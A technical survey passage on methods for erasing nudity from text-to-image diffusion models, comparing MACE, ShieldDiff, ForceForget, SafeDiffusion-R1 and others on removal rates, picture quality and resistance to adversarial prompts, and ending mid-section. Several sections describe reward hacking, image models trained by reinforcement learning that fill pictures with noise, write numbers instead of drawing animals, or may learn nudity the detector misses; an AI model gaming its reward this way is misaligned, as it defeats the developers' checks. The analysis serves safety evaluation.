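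MACE, also from 2024, is designed to erase many concepts at once. It trains a separate LoRA for each concept and then calculates a single set of weights that combines them with little interference. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts at once, but that training a LoRA for each takes a lot of computation. MACE also depends on the denoising process, so it can't be used on image generators that don't have one. Before training, the developer has to process the concepts the model should keep and mark the unwanted content in pictures with a separate tool that can take up 28 GB of memory.

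SalUn tries to limit the damage by updating only the weights with the most influence on the unwanted concept, as Kim and Qi explain. For nudity, this didn't keep the damage small. Kumar and colleagues report an FID of 70.96 on everyday captions after SalUn, compared with 37.35 for the unmodified model and 37.41 for UCE. This fits the earlier finding that models edited with SalUn often draw a clothed person unrelated to the prompt. The weights that matter most for nudity are probably also important for people in general.

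SafeGen edits the self-attention layers, which don't take the prompt as input. Its developers trained it on images, including harmless pictures of people so that the model could still generate such pictures. In principle, the wording of a prompt shouldn't affect how well SafeGen works, and the results partly support this. In Han and Li's tests, NudeNet found no nudity in 98.9% of SafeGen's images from one set of adversarial prompts and 81.8% from another, compared with 96.3% and 63.5% for ESD. On the ordinary I2P prompts, however, SafeGen's images still contained 405 exposed body parts, three times as many as ESD's. This may be because SafeGen reacts to very explicit pictures, which adversarial prompts are meant to produce, but misses the partial nudity common in I2P.

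AdvUnlearn adds adversarial training to ESD. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes it as two nested problems. The inner one searches for prompts that bring the concept back, and the outer one trains the model to erase the concept for those prompts too. Another term penalises changes to a set of concepts that the model should retain. AdvUnlearn's developers tried editing different parts of the model and got the best resistance to attacks with the text encoder.

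The same idea appears in a simpler form in a method by Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*. They keep ESD's target but add a small disturbance δ to the concept's vector:

loss = ‖ε_θ(zₜ, c + δ) − target‖²

At each training step, the software searches for the δ within a fixed limit that best restores the concept. The model therefore learns to erase the vectors near "nudity" as well as "nudity" itself. This lowered the success rate of the strongest attack tested by 30 percentage points. But harmless concepts also have vectors in this range, so a larger limit for δ should increase both the resistance to attacks and the damage to those concepts.

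SAeUron, from 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) by combining as few features as possible from a large collection. These features often correspond to something a person can recognise, whereas a single activation is usually involved in many concepts. A developer can therefore look for the features that become active when the model draws nudity and suppress them, which should do little damage if they have no other function. Kumar and colleagues list 18 exposed body parts for SAeUron on I2P and 23 for AdvUnlearn, compared with 66 for RECE and 109 for MACE. By this measure, the newer methods clearly outperform the early ones, as do reinforcement-learning methods such as ForceForget.

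### Losing the person along with the nudity

Erasing nudity can also erase people, since the training pictures nearly always show the two together. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim and colleagues measured this loss with their test of whether CLIP still recognises a "person" in simple portraits. The table also gives the share of images that showed nudity when nobody was attacking the model:

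| Model | Images with nudity | "Person" recognised | FID on everyday captions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 35.2% | 97% | 14.12 | none |
| ESD | 3.2% | 89% | 13.75 | 41 minutes |
| UCE | 2.3% | 83% | 14.31 | not given |
| RECE | 0.9% | 83% | 14.62 | under 1 minute |
| MACE | 0.0% | 95% | 12.70 | not given |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.6% | 36% | 15.53 | 21.8 hours |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 11% | 17.83 | 25 minutes |
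| ReCARE | 0.0% | 94% | 13.85 | 30 minutes |

STEREO, a 2025 method designed to withstand attacks, did by far the most damage. It was also among the hardest to break. The CCE attack succeeded 20% of the time against STEREO, compared with 53% against ESD.

STEREO's low score fits the poor quality of its portraits, but AdvUnlearn's figures are inconsistent. AdvUnlearn produced nudity in 23.6% of images without an attack but in only 1.2% under the UnlearnDiff attack, and an attack shouldn't make a model safer. When Kim and colleagues repeated the portrait test with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, AdvUnlearn scored 80%, far above the unmodified model's 47%. They still write that AdvUnlearn remained the weakest. Either some of these numbers are wrong or the test depends heavily on which model does the recognising.

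Smaller differences in the table don't mean much either, because another table in the same paper gives 91% and 96% for UCE and RECE instead of 83%. Still, Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.905 between their scores and human counts of the concepts in the pictures, across methods and subjects, so the large losses are probably real.

The damage also depends on what the developer erases. After MACE erased nudity, the model still drew people, but after MACE erased the style of Van Gogh, whose best-known painting is of a starry night, the model's score for drawing stars fell from 89% to 5%.

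A general test for "person" can also miss losses that matter to users. Han and Li generated 2,750 pictures of 110 celebrities after erasing nudity and used face-recognition software to check who was in them. MACE scored 95% in the other test, so the model could evidently still draw a person, but it often failed to reproduce the celebrities' appearance. This might be an advantage for a developer worried about fake nudes of real people, but it also suggests that MACE changed how the model draws faces.

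Other losses have no obvious connection with nudity. Kumar and colleagues tested RECE on prompts that ask for two objects in one picture. The unmodified model drew both correctly in 39.65% of cases and the edited model in 27.02%. For single objects, the rate fell only from 97.81% to 94.69%. RECE edits the matrices that pass every word to the denoiser, so a small error may matter more when the model has to keep two objects apart than when it draws one. The team was promoting a rival method, and RECE was the only erasure method it tested this way, so it isn't clear whether others do better.

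Kim and colleagues' own method, ReCARE (2026), tries to prevent the loss of people by choosing the keep list automatically. It starts from pictures of the unwanted concept and uses CLIP to find the words that match them best. For nudity, these include harmless words such as "person", near-synonyms such as "naked", and irrelevant ones such as the name "Scarlett". To sort them, ReCARE measures how much of each word's vector e lies outside the direction of the erased concept's vector e_c:

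r = ‖e · (I − e_c e_cᵀ)‖

In the two-dimensional example, "swimsuit" has r = 0.6 and "person" has r = 0.8, while a perfect synonym for nudity would have r = 0. ReCARE groups the words into six clusters and discards the one with the lowest average r because it is too close to nudity, and the one with the highest because it is irrelevant. It then removes individual words that are still too suggestive, such as "stripped".

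Training uses the remaining, harmless words in two losses. One keeps the model's predictions for these words the same as before. The other moves its predictions for "nudity" and related vectors towards those for the harmless words, minus the direction of nudity. A prompt for a nude person should therefore produce a person rather than an empty scene or a distorted figure.

Sorting the words helps. When Kim and colleagues used the unsorted list, the person score fell from 94% to 88% and the success rate of the CCE attack rose from 11% to 27%, presumably because the method then protected some words it should have erased. The complete method has the best balance in their table, but they designed both the method and the test. They also checked only one harmless concept for each erased one, so a high score for "person" is weak evidence that the model preserves subjects closer to nudity, such as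 swimsuits.

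## ShieldDiff, which trains the model with a nudity penalty

ShieldDiff trains the model by reinforcement learning, using an existing algorithm called DDPO. It generates pictures, scores each with a nudity detector, and changes the weights so that pictures with good scores become more likely. Unlike ESD and UCE, it does not move the model's output for "nudity" towards a calculated target. Han and colleagues, most of them at Huawei's research center in Munich, published ShieldDiff in October 2024, after an earlier version in July.

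### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The aim is to raise the average reward of the model's pictures:

J(θ) = average of r(x₀, c)

Here c is the prompt, x₀ is the finished picture, and r is the reward, which can be any score a program can compute from the picture and the prompt.

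DDPO works with the individual denoising steps. It doesn't directly raise the probability that the model draws a good picture, because countless paths through the noise end in the same picture and nobody can calculate that probability exactly. At each step, the model receives the prompt, the step number and the current latent, and its action is to choose the next latent. The reward comes only after the last step, when there is a picture to score.

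DDPO uses a scheduler that adds a little fresh noise at every step, so the next latent is a random draw from a bell curve. The denoiser's prediction sets the centre of the curve, and the step number sets its width. A simple formula gives the exact probability of each draw.

Suppose that for one number in the latent, the centre is 0.50 and the draw is 0.58. If the finished picture gets a good reward, training moves the centre towards 0.58, which makes similar values more likely, and if the reward is bad, training moves it the other way. All 50 steps of a picture share the same reward, including steps that had nothing to do with the nudity. The model therefore learns very little from one picture, and Black and colleagues generated 256 for each round of training.

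### The policy gradient

The direction in which to change the weights is the gradient of J. In the version of DDPO that worked best, it is

∇J = average of Σₜ [p_θ(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) / p_old(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c)] · ∇ log p_θ(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) · r(x₀, c)

The sum runs over the denoising steps. The middle factor, ∇ log p_θ, is the direction in which to change the weights to make a step more likely, and the reward determines how far to go in that direction, or whether to go in the opposite one. Han and colleagues print this formula without the logarithm, which must be a slip, because the result would then not be the gradient of the average reward. The formula doesn't contain the derivative of r, so the developer can use a detector such as NudeNet as it is, without knowing how it works inside.

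The fraction is an importance weight. Generating pictures is slow, so DDPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the pictures come from a slightly outdated version of the model, p_old. If the current model is 1.2 times as likely as p_old to take a certain step, that step counts 1.2 times as much. This correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ too much, so DDPO limits it by clipping. Once a well-rewarded step has become 0.01% more likely than under p_old, it has no further effect on that round's updates. Black and colleagues found they needed a much narrower limit than is usual in reinforcement learning.

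They also adjusted the rewards for each prompt by subtracting the prompt's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the pictures for one prompt have an average reward of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a reward of 0.3 becomes +1 and a reward of −0.1 becomes −1. The model thus learns from the differences between pictures for the same prompt. When every picture for a prompt is equally bad, the model learns nothing from that prompt directly. For example, the unmodified model never successfully drew "a dolphin riding a bike", and its results for this prompt improved only because training on easier prompts carried over.

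DDPO got higher rewards on all three tasks in the comparison than reward-weighted regression, an older method that trains the model on its own best pictures as if they were ordinary training data. Black (2023), in a blog post also called *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, offers a version of DDPO with LoRA that runs in less than 10 GB of graphics memory, so it doesn't need a large computer.

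### Models that exploit their reward

A reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a model can find unintended ways to raise it. Black and colleagues rewarded one model for pictures that are hard to compress. It first drew sharp edges and fine detail, and eventually nothing but noise. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward measured how well the description fitted a prompt for a certain number of animals. The image model learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals, as in one picture of eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

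Black and colleagues report that on every task, the model eventually destroyed all meaningful content to maximise the reward. There was no general way to prevent this. A common remedy is to add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but they cite evidence that this may work no better than stopping early. They inspected the pictures by eye and picked the last saved version of the model before the quality collapsed.

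### A reward with two parts

ShieldDiff applies DDPO to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trains only a LoRA. One part of its reward is a nudity penalty. NudeNet looks for five kinds of exposed body part: buttocks, anus, female breasts, and female and male genitalia. Each has its own weight, depending on how much it contributes to the nudity of the picture. The other part is the CLIP score, which rewards pictures that match the prompt. In symbols, this description amounts to

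r(x₀, c) = CLIP(x₀, c) − Σₖ wₖ · sₖ(x₀)

where sₖ is NudeNet's confidence that body part k is exposed and wₖ is the weight for that part. Take the prompt "a nude woman on a beach" and three invented pictures, with a weight of 1:

| Picture | CLIP score | NudeNet's confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude woman on a beach | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Woman in a swimsuit on a beach | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
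| Grey texture | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

With the nudity penalty alone, the swimsuit and the grey texture would both score zero, so training would not favor the swimsuit. When Han and colleagues left out the CLIP reward, the pictures lost some quality and matched their prompts less well. The CLIP reward also applies to harmless prompts, where it helps the model keep its ordinary abilities.

Han and colleagues call their method text-agnostic because the reward depends mainly on the picture. A euphemism that leads to a nude picture gets the same penalty as an explicit word, so the developer doesn't need to list the words that can lead to nudity. But the model still has to generalise from its training prompts to all others. Black and colleagues got encouraging results when they trained a model to draw more attractive pictures of 45 common animals. The improvement carried over very well to other animals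 and somewhat less well to everyday objects.

The same training works with other rewards. Han and colleagues also rewarded the model for drawing faces that differ from a celebrity's real face, and the resulting portraits no longer resembled that person. A developer could use this reward against fake nudes of real people, although the paper shows only a few examples.

### Removal rates and picture quality

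Han and colleagues compared ShieldDiff with four erasure methods, with the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and with Stable Diffusion's own image checker. One of the erasure methods, Selective Amnesia (SA), borrows from research on how a network can learn new things without forgetting old ones, and retrains the model to draw something else in place of the unwanted concept. The first three columns give the removal rate for the five body parts, and the methods are in order of their rate on I2P:

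| Method | I2P, sexual prompts | DiffusionDB | NSFW list | CLIP score, I2P | CLIP score, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | not given | not given | not given | 27.28 | 26.39 | 19.59 |
| SalUn | 100% | 99.91% | 100% | 19.07 | 23.37 | 38.17 |
| ESD | 99.14% | 98.65% | 100% | 24.39 | 25.09 | 21.22 |
| ShieldDiff | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.73% | 26.05 | 26.25 | 24.63 |
| SLD (max) | 97.1% | 97.3% | 95.80% | 22.64 | 23.61 | 36.02 |
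| SA | 91.93% | 96.22% | 99.57% | 23.50 | 25.91 | 29.52 |
| SafeGen | 83.3% | 86.82% | 98.45% | 24.18 | 26.37 | 20.64 |
| Image checker | 82.06% | 57.93% | 93.07% | – | – | – |

ShieldDiff ranks third at removing nudity on I2P and DiffusionDB, behind SalUn and ESD, and fifth on the NSFW list, ahead of only SLD and the image checker. In the July version of the paper, Han and colleagues compared it only with SafeGen and SLD and wrote that it surpassed the state of the art. After adding ESD, SA and SalUn to the comparison, they called the results competitive.

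With one picture for each of I2P's 931 sexual prompts, NudeNet would have flagged about 20 pictures from ShieldDiff, 27 from SLD and 8 from ESD. Chance could easily explain the difference between ShieldDiff and SLD, but the difference between ShieldDiff and ESD is more likely to be real.

The table doesn't give a nudity rate for the unmodified model. Han and Li later measured a rate of 78.3% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4, using the same prompts and counting the same five body parts. If the rate was the same for the model in the table, ShieldDiff removed about 90% of the nude pictures, ESD 96%, SLD 87%, SafeGen 23% and the image checker only 17%. These are rough estimates because the baseline comes from another paper and another version of the model.

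ShieldDiff's advantage is that its CLIP scores stay close to the original model's. On everyday captions, the scores are almost the same. On the sexual prompts, ShieldDiff's score is closer to the original's than any other method's is, which suggests that it keeps more of the requested scene. ESD often drew a wood texture instead of the requested picture, and SafeGen masked the whole picture for the prompt "beautiful woman". Han and colleagues also tested paintings, sketches, animation and sculpture, where nudity looks different than it does in photographs. They show examples in which ShieldDiff drew a clean, safe picture and SafeGen failed.

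FID worsens from 19.59 to 24.63, a larger change than with ESD or SafeGen, so ShieldDiff noticeably changed the look of ordinary pictures. Yet its pictures got the highest score from a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture, 4.915 compared with 4.683 for the original. Han and colleagues take this as a sign of high quality, but it could also indicate a change of style, since this predictor gives its best scores mostly to artwork. Black and colleagues' models drifted towards cartoons and illustrations without any reward for doing so, and Han and Li warn of the same effect. Someone who wants photographs may not consider such a change an improvement.

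### The NRLSA metric

NRLSA, short for "Nudity Removal Level with Safe Alignment", is Han and colleagues' answer to the ambiguity of the CLIP score on unsafe prompts:

NRLSA = (1 − highest nudity confidence) × CLIP score

With the CLIP scores from the invented example multiplied by 100, the nude picture gets (1 − 0.80) × 30 = 6 and the swimsuit picture gets (1 − 0) × 27 = 27. The grey texture would get 15, so a ruined picture ranks above a nude one but below a safe picture that fits the prompt. This order is sensible, but the formula uses only the highest confidence, so a picture with one exposed body part can score the same as a picture with five.

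| Method | I2P, sexual prompts | DiffusionDB | NSFW list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 23.90 | 24.98 | 13.47 |
| SA | 21.56 | 22.96 | 17.16 |
| SalUn | 19.02 | 20.12 | 16.01 |
| SafeGen | 21.39 | 21.39 | 15.32 |
| SLD (max) | 22.09 | 24.18 | 12.56 |
| ShieldDiff | 25.27 | 27.12 | 15.00 |

ShieldDiff leads on the first two sets but ranks fourth on the NSFW list, behind SA, SalUn and SafeGen. That list consists of extremely explicit keywords, so its prompts probably leave little room for ShieldDiff's main strength, preserving harmless content.

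The metric also adds little information to CLIP when comparing ShieldDiff, ESD, SalUn and SLD on I2P. NudeNet rarely finds anything in these methods' pictures, so their NRLSA scores are between 97% and 100% of their CLIP scores and give the same ranking. ShieldDiff's good result on NRLSA is unsurprising because its training rewards the two scores that the metric combines, NudeNet and CLIP.

### Adversarial prompts

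For the black-box test, Han and colleagues ran the attack program SneakyPrompt separately against three models, without giving it access to their weights. NudeNet found nudity in 3.3% of the pictures from ShieldDiff, compared with 6.8% for SLD and 18.7% for SafeGen.

This is a good result, but the test leaves out the strongest competitors. In the July version, Han and colleagues said they chose SLD and SafeGen because they knew of no better methods. By October, their table showed ESD and SalUn removing more nudity than either, but the attack test still covered only the original three. Also, SneakyPrompt was built to get past safety filters rather than models with changed weights, so an attack designed for edited models might succeed more often.

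### Starting from an existing picture

Stable Diffusion can also edit a user's picture by adding noise to it, then denoising it with a new prompt. Han and colleagues used a strength of 0.5, which runs about half of the denoising steps. This preserves much of the original picture and gives the model fewer steps to remove any nudity.

The unmodified model generated 800 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a nude person", and each safer model edited every picture five times. Each result's score is the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores, so lower is better. On average, ESD scored 1.56, SafeGen 1.46 and ShieldDiff 1.29.

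ShieldDiff had the lowest nudity score, but 1.29 is still poor, about 39 times its score of 0.033 for the sexual prompts in I2P. No single detection can score more than 1, so the edited pictures contained more than one exposed body part on average. When Han and Li later ran nearly the same test, NudeNet found only 12.4% of ESD's pictures and 18.8% of SafeGen's free of nudity. ShieldDiff's score is only 17% below ESD's and 11% below SafeGen's, so most of its pictures probably still showed nudity. Han and colleagues show an example of ShieldDiff turning a nude picture into a safe one, but the average suggests that this was an exception.

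A more worrying misuse is asking for a nude version of a photo of a clothed person. In Han and colleagues' example, the unmodified model and SafeGen both produced nudity, while ESD, SalUn and ShieldDiff did not. They measured only edits of nude pictures, so this example gives little evidence of how often ShieldDiff would prevent a fake nude.

### One detector for training and grading

The biggest weakness of ShieldDiff's evaluation is that it uses NudeNet both to set the training penalty and to measure the results. According to the July version, both steps used the same list of five body parts. A nude picture that NudeNet misses gets no penalty in training and counts as a success in the test.

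Such pictures may even earn the highest reward. In the invented example, a picture of a nude woman whose nudity NudeNet misses would get 0.30, more than the picture of the woman in the swimsuit, because it fits the prompt better. For explicit prompts, the CLIP reward therefore pushes the model towards nudity that NudeNet doesn't detect.

The effect could be large even if the model never learns a trick like the misspelled turtles. Suppose that the unmodified model draws 1,000 pictures for sexual prompts. NudeNet detects nudity in 600 and misses it in 60, and the other 340 are safe. Training then reduces the detected group to 20, and the other two groups grow in proportion to fill the gap:

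| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nude and detected | 600 | 20 |
| Nude but missed | 60 | 147 |
| Safe | 340 | 833 |

The removal rate measured by NudeNet would now be 98%, but the true rate would be about 83%. Although the detector itself hasn't changed, it would miss almost nine in ten nude pictures after training, compared with one in 11 before.

This assumes that the model represents detected and missed nudity separately, but it probably represents them similarly, so training against one should also reduce the other. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is probably to draw clothes, which the model already does well. The paper's sample pictures support this more favourable view, but Han and colleagues selected them. The high CLIP score on sexual prompts doesn't settle the matter, because both a well-preserved safe scene and undetected nudity would produce one.

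NudeNet's false positives can also affect training. Kil and colleagues raised its threshold to 0.8 because it flags many harmless pictures at lower settings. If NudeNet flags a man's bare chest or a tight top as nudity during training, ShieldDiff learns to avoid these too. Tests on everyday captions would hardly reveal this, so a test on swimwear, sport and classical art would be more informative.

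Han and colleagues manually checked the pictures flagged in the SneakyPrompt test and found only false positives. This partly answers the criticism, since it suggests that the true rate may be below 3.3%. But they did not check the other 96.7% of the pictures, which would include any nudity that NudeNet missed. To find it, someone would have to inspect a random sample of those pictures.

A second detector would be cheaper. Black and colleagues similarly trained a model with one measure of picture quality and graded it with another. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, which showed that the model had started to exploit the first measure. The second detector will also miss some nudity. The stricter review in *VisualErase*, for example, missed 4 of the 19 pictures that showed nudity in a labelled set of 83, though it raised no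 false alarms. Still, a model that has never trained against a detector has had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

Developers can also make the reward harder to exploit. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, combine NudeNet's score with one from OpenAI's moderation service, so a picture has to get past both. This probably helps but may not be enough. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining several rewards only partly stops image models from exploiting them, and that the models still tended to produce visibly flawed pictures. However, that study examined rewards for beauty and for matching the prompt, not for safety.

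ForceForget, a later paper by ShieldDiff co-authors Han and Li, trains with a different NSFW classifier and uses NudeNet only to evaluate the results.

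## Reinforcement learning methods since ShieldDiff

ForceForget (Han and Li, ICML 2026) is trained with DDPO, like ShieldDiff, but uses a different nudity detector for the reward. Other recent methods replace both the detector and the algorithm, or leave the image model unchanged and train a small network to correct its images.

### ForceForget's reward

ForceForget trains on only four prompts: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". In each round, the model draws 32 pictures for prompts picked at random from the four. An image classifier then gives each picture one score for "neutral" and one for "porn", and the safety reward is

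r_safe = 1 · neutral − 2 · porn

A picture with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.7, and one with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 gets −1.4.

ShieldDiff also rewards a picture for matching its prompt. When the prompt is explicit, this reward can favour nudity that the detector misses. ForceForget instead uses a captioning model called BLIP to describe the picture, deletes the sexual words from the description, and uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches what remains. For example, "a nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair".

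Almost any coherent picture fits its own caption, so this comparison alone wouldn't stop the model from drawing a tree for "naked". Han and Li therefore add a fixed target:

r_align = CLIP(picture, cleaned caption) + CLIP(picture, "a photo of person wearing cloth")

The safety and alignment rewards are scaled to the same range and added with equal weights. Like the replacement concept in an erasure method such as UCE, the fixed target gives the model something definite to draw in place of nudity.

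### The adapter on the last four tokens

DDPO removed nudity slowly with this reward, so Han and Li added a "safe adapter" to the cross-attention layers. The first 73 of the 77 prompt vectors pass through the usual key and value matrices, which a LoRA modifies. The last four pass through separate matrices in the adapter.

A short prompt such as "nudity" takes up only the front of the list. The last four vectors are padding, so the adapter can change them without disturbing the words. The padding still affects the picture because every region can use all 77 vectors. In a prompt long enough to fill the list, however, the adapter would change some of the user's words.

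When Han and Li applied the adapter to the front of the list, the model followed harmless prompts less well. The best number of tokens is less clear. The removal rate on I2P's sexual prompts was 97.96% with four tokens, 83.67% with eight, 96.78% with 16 and 83.35% with 32. Han and Li suggest that larger adapters need longer training, but that doesn't explain the good result with 16.

### ForceForget's ablations

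The results for different reward weights are just as uneven. The three mixed settings trained for 60 epochs (rounds of training), and the figures for a single reward are from epoch 50:

| Safety weight : alignment weight | Removal rate, I2P sexual prompts | CLIP score, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment reward only | 93.89% | 31.01 |
| 1 : 2 | 91.41% | 30.90 |
| 1 : 1 | 97.96% | 30.79 |
| 2 : 1 | 81.95% | 31.00 |
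| Safety reward only | 96.13% | 29.84 |

The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a removal rate of 78.3% on these prompts. Compared with this baseline, the alignment reward alone removed about 72% of the nude pictures, the safety reward alone 82%, and equal weights 91%. The alignment reward probably works this well without a nudity detector because it favors images of a clothed person. The safety reward alone reduces prompt fidelity more, as Han and Li expected. Its CLIP score fell to 21.16 at epoch 40 and was back near 30 ten epochs later, which could be a temporary breakdown or a misprint.

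The result for 2 : 1 is hard to explain, because this setting lies between equal weights and the safety reward alone, which both worked well, yet it removed only about 17% of the nude pictures. Training runs probably vary a lot by chance, but Han and Li give only one result per setting. The table is therefore only weak evidence for using both rewards, and it can't show which weights are best.

The same caution applies to the weights in the safety reward. Doubling the penalty for "porn" raised the removal rate from 82.92% to 97.96%, but doubling the credit for "neutral" instead also raised it, to 90.98%.

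Training took 12 GPU hours on V100s, and the finished model runs at normal speed. On the full I2P set, NudeNet counted 38 exposed body parts, down from 810, and 28 of the 38 were feet, bellies or armpits. The weights trained for Stable Diffusion 1.4 also work without further training in version 1.5, where they raised the removal rate to 99.2%. FLUX would need a different adapter because its text and image tokens exchange information in both directions.

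CLIP supplied part of the reward, so the CLIP scores are a less independent check than NudeNet, which took no part in the training.

### SafeDiffusion-R1's safety direction

SafeDiffusion-R1, which Kumar and colleagues published in May 2026, computes its reward with HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained further on people's preferences between generated pictures. It doesn't use a nudity detector. The usual reward, the similarity between the picture and the prompt, would favour nudity whenever the prompt describes it, so Kumar and colleagues move the prompt's vector before making the comparison.

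They first encode five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". The average safe vector minus the average unsafe vector, scaled to a length of 1, is the safety direction v. If a prompt's vector z has a negative similarity to v, the prompt counts as unsafe, and the reward for a picture with vector x is

r = x · z′, where z′ = (z + 0.5v) / ‖z + 0.5v‖

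For other prompts, the reward is x · z. The image model always receives the original prompt, so it has to learn to generate a safe picture from an unsafe prompt.

Suppose that the vectors have only two numbers, that v is (0, 1), and that an unsafe prompt is at (0.8, −0.6). The steered vector z′ is then about (0.99, −0.12), and three possible pictures get these rewards:

| Picture | Vector | Reward without steering | Reward with steering |
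|---|---|---|---|
| Nude, as requested | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Same scene with clothes | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Safe but unrelated | (0, 1) | −0.60 | −0.12 |

Steering at a strength of 0.5 moves the clothed picture into first place and leaves the unrelated one last. At a strength of 5, the unrelated picture would come first with 0.98, and the model would learn to ignore the prompt.

The choice of phrases also matters. One of the safe phrases is "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". Models like CLIP handle negation poorly, so this phrase's embedding may be closer to those of the unsafe phrases than intended.

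### Group-relative advantages

SafeDiffusion-R1 replaces DDPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that researchers first used to train language models in mathematics. For every prompt, the image model draws a group of pictures, 16 in the main experiments. Each picture's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

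Take a group of four pictures with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, and the standard deviation is

√((0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4²) / 4) = 0.316

The advantages are therefore about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the first two pictures more likely and those that produced the other two less likely. As in DDPO, clipping limits the size of each update. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting too far.

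Rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same advantages. This is useful because typical rewards differ between prompts. Kumar and colleagues report about 0.25 to 0.30 for harmless prompts and below 0.08 for explicit pictures. But rewards of 0.504, 0.502, 0.498 and 0.496 would also give the same advantages, although the four pictures are almost equally good and the differences may be noise.

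GRPO is a smaller change from DDPO than Kumar and colleagues suggest. DDPO already adjusts rewards by each prompt's mean and standard deviation, but it calculates these over several rounds, while GRPO uses a single group. DDPO also generates new pictures throughout training, as GRPO does, although Kumar and colleagues classify it as offline, meaning that it learns from pictures made in advance.

### Two models behind the headline figures

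Kumar and colleagues trained on about 1,900 nudity prompts written by the language model Grok and more than 7,100 harmless prompts about combinations of objects. A full training run took about 72 GPU hours.

The abstract reports 15 nudity detections on I2P and a share of inappropriate images of 18.07%, but no single model achieved both:

| Model | Exposed body parts, I2P | Inappropriate images, I2P | FID, COCO |
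|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 646 | 48.9% | 37.35 |
| Safe and unsafe phrases | 31 | 18.07% | 52.28 |
| Unsafe phrases only | 15 | 33.43% | 48.50 |

The version with both kinds of phrases looks better for sexual content as well as for inappropriate content in general. On I2P's sexual prompts, Q16 flagged 11.60% of its images and 27.18% of the other model's. The other model has fewer nudity detections, with 15, but most of its lead comes from feet, bellies and armpits. Without these, it has three detections and the version with both kinds of phrases has four.

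This version also did better than the unmodified model on GenEval, which tests whether a picture shows the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. Its score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%, mostly because it drew two requested objects correctly in 61.36% of cases instead of 39.65%. The harmless training prompts closely resemble GenEval's. Training on nudity prompts alone raised the score to only 44.12%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from training on these similar prompts. At the same time, FID worsened from 37 to 52.

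Other versions of the reward failed badly. When Kumar and colleagues used much larger sets of safe and unsafe phrases, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. When they only penalised similarity to the nudity prompts, the model removed nearly all nudity but drew blurred pictures without recognisable structure.

Kumar and colleagues train the model with HPSv2 and evaluate it with NudeNet and Q16. Q16 and HPSv2 both build on CLIP and may share some of its weaknesses, so NudeNet is the more independent check. However, the steering strength was chosen by comparing nudity rates, so a detector had some indirect influence on the method.

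### A critic for every denoising step

DDPO and GRPO give every denoising step of a picture the same credit. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, try to distribute it more accurately. They train a second network, the critic, to look at an unfinished picture and predict the reward that the finished one will get. The advantage of a step is then

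Aₜ = r(x₀, c) − V(zₜ, c, t)

where r is the actual reward and V is the critic's prediction before that step.

Suppose a finished picture gets a reward of 0.9, and the critic predicted 0.30 with 40 steps to go, 0.35 with 25 to go and 0.88 with ten to go. Subtracting these predictions from the reward gives advantages of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.02. The last ten steps get hardly any credit because the picture was almost certain to be safe by then. The earliest steps get a large share, even though the prediction barely changed until later.

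The software makes a prediction by decoding the noisy latent into a picture and passing it, with the step number, to a network based on CLIP. In a test with objects, giving the critic the step number raised its accuracy from 29.75% to 43.25%. A critic that is wrong more than half the time can still help, because its prediction doesn't depend on the step that the model takes next. Subtracting the prediction therefore doesn't change the average direction of training, and a poor critic only leaves more random variation.

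When trained with a reward for attractive pictures, the method learned faster than DDPO and reached higher rewards. Vysotskyi and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison for nudity, so it's unknown how much the critic helps there.

For nudity, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the probability of NSFW content according to a public detector from Falconsai. On I2P, NudeNet detected 40 exposed body parts in the trained model's images, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the team trained version 1.5. Of the 40, 17 were female breasts and only 14 were feet, bellies or armpits. ForceForget had a similar total of 38, but only six were female breasts.

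This reward does not encourage the model to follow the prompt or to preserve harmless subjects. The CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.27. In separate experiments that each removed one of 20 kinds of object, the model still drew the others recognisably in 81.64% of cases. Vysotskyi and colleagues suggest adding a reward for prompt fit and warn that a model could learn to fool the detector instead of removing the concept. A training run took two to five hours on one H100 GPU.

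### Correcting a picture during generation

Han and Lee's method, from October 2026, leaves the image model's weights unchanged. It trains a separate network of about 0.8 million weights to set how strongly to correct the picture during generation. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) also corrects the picture during generation, but by a fixed rule.

Every five steps, the software estimates what the finished latent will be:

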